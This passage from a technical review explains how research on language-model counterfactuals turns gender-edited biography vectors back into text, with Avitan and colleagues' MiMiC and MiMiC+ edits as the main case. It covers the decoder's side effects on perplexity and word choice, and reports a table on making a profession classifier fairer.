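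The researchers also trained models on images of shapes in which colour was strongly correlated with the class. Changing the colour altered an ordinary model's prediction about 17% of the time, but only 2% of the time for a model trained together with its counterfactuals. A developer would welcome this reduced reliance on colour, but the counterfactuals then explain a classifier that the training has altered, as in the further training by Laguna and colleagues.

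### Turning an edited vector back into text

Many edits of language models rely on a premise stated in *CausaLM* (2020), that comparing a text's representation with an edited one approximates comparing the text with a suitably rewritten version. Rewriting the text itself avoids the need for this premise. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, an algorithm follows a sentence's grammatical tree to adjust the words that depend on the changed one. The resulting state is one that a prompt can produce, because it comes from running the model on the rewritten sentence.

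Avitan and colleagues work in the other direction, from an edited vector back to text:

$$s' = \mathrm{enc}^{-1}\big(f(\mathrm{enc}(s))\big)$$

Here s is a short biography, enc is the encoder, and f is the edit to gender. The decoder, enc⁻¹, writes a first guess, encodes it, and revises it using the difference between the guess's vector and the vector being decoded. One of the edits, MiMiC, applies a form of plausibility to whole groups by transforming the vectors of men's biographies so that their mean and covariance match those of women's. A stronger version, MiMiC+, then pushes each vector further in the same direction.

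Most readers recognised the new gender after a MiMiC edit, but fluent output is poor evidence that an edited vector was natural, because the decoder evidently makes text more conventional by itself. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. Original biographies averaged 22.6, biographies that the decoder rebuilt without any edit averaged 18.2, and the averages for edited biographies ranged from 18.3 to 19.1.

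Avitan and colleagues compared word frequencies in the edited texts with those in texts the decoder had rebuilt without an edit, to separate the edit's effects from the decoder's. Editing from female to male made "developer" more frequent, and editing from male to female often replaced a doctor's "Dr." with "Ms". These shifts probably reflect associations in the biographies, but some may come from the decoder, which also changes numbers and places. In one example, a lawyer's biography that originally listed no specialities gained several, including bankruptcy and family law.

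Extra changes can also appear without this kind of decoder. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes an edit to a model's knowledge of where the Louvre is. When the researchers generated counterfactual versions of 75 sentences about the museum, unrelated parts of the sentences changed along with its location.

Conversion to text can also lose the edit entirely. When Mishra and colleagues replaced each steered state with that of the nearest token, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the steered behaviour disappeared. Encoding the decoded text again and measuring its distance from the edited vector would help reveal both this loss and any additions, provided that one compares this error with the same error for unedited biographies. A much larger error after the edit would mean the decoder had found no text that fits the edited vector well.

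Avitan and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use the texts to make a profession classifier fairer. The gap in the table summarises, across professions, the difference between how often the classifier correctly identifies men's and women's professions.

| Training texts | Accuracy (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.4 | 14.3 |
| Biographies rebuilt without an edit | 81.5 | 13.7 |
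| Originals with indications of gender removed | 85.3 | 11.2 |
| Originals plus texts with gender erased | 86.6 | 13.0 |
| Originals plus MiMiC texts | 86.1 | 12.1 |
| Originals plus MiMiC+ texts | 85.8 | 10.6 |

Training only on rebuilt biographies lowered accuracy by about five points, which suggests that the decoder loses information about people's work. Adding edited texts to the originals reduced the gap with little or no loss of accuracy. MiMiC+ reduced the gap most, although its texts overused stereotypical signs of gender, so a developer can benefit from examples that are not especially realistic. The other two edits reduced the gap less than removing pronouns and other signs of gender from the original biographies did.
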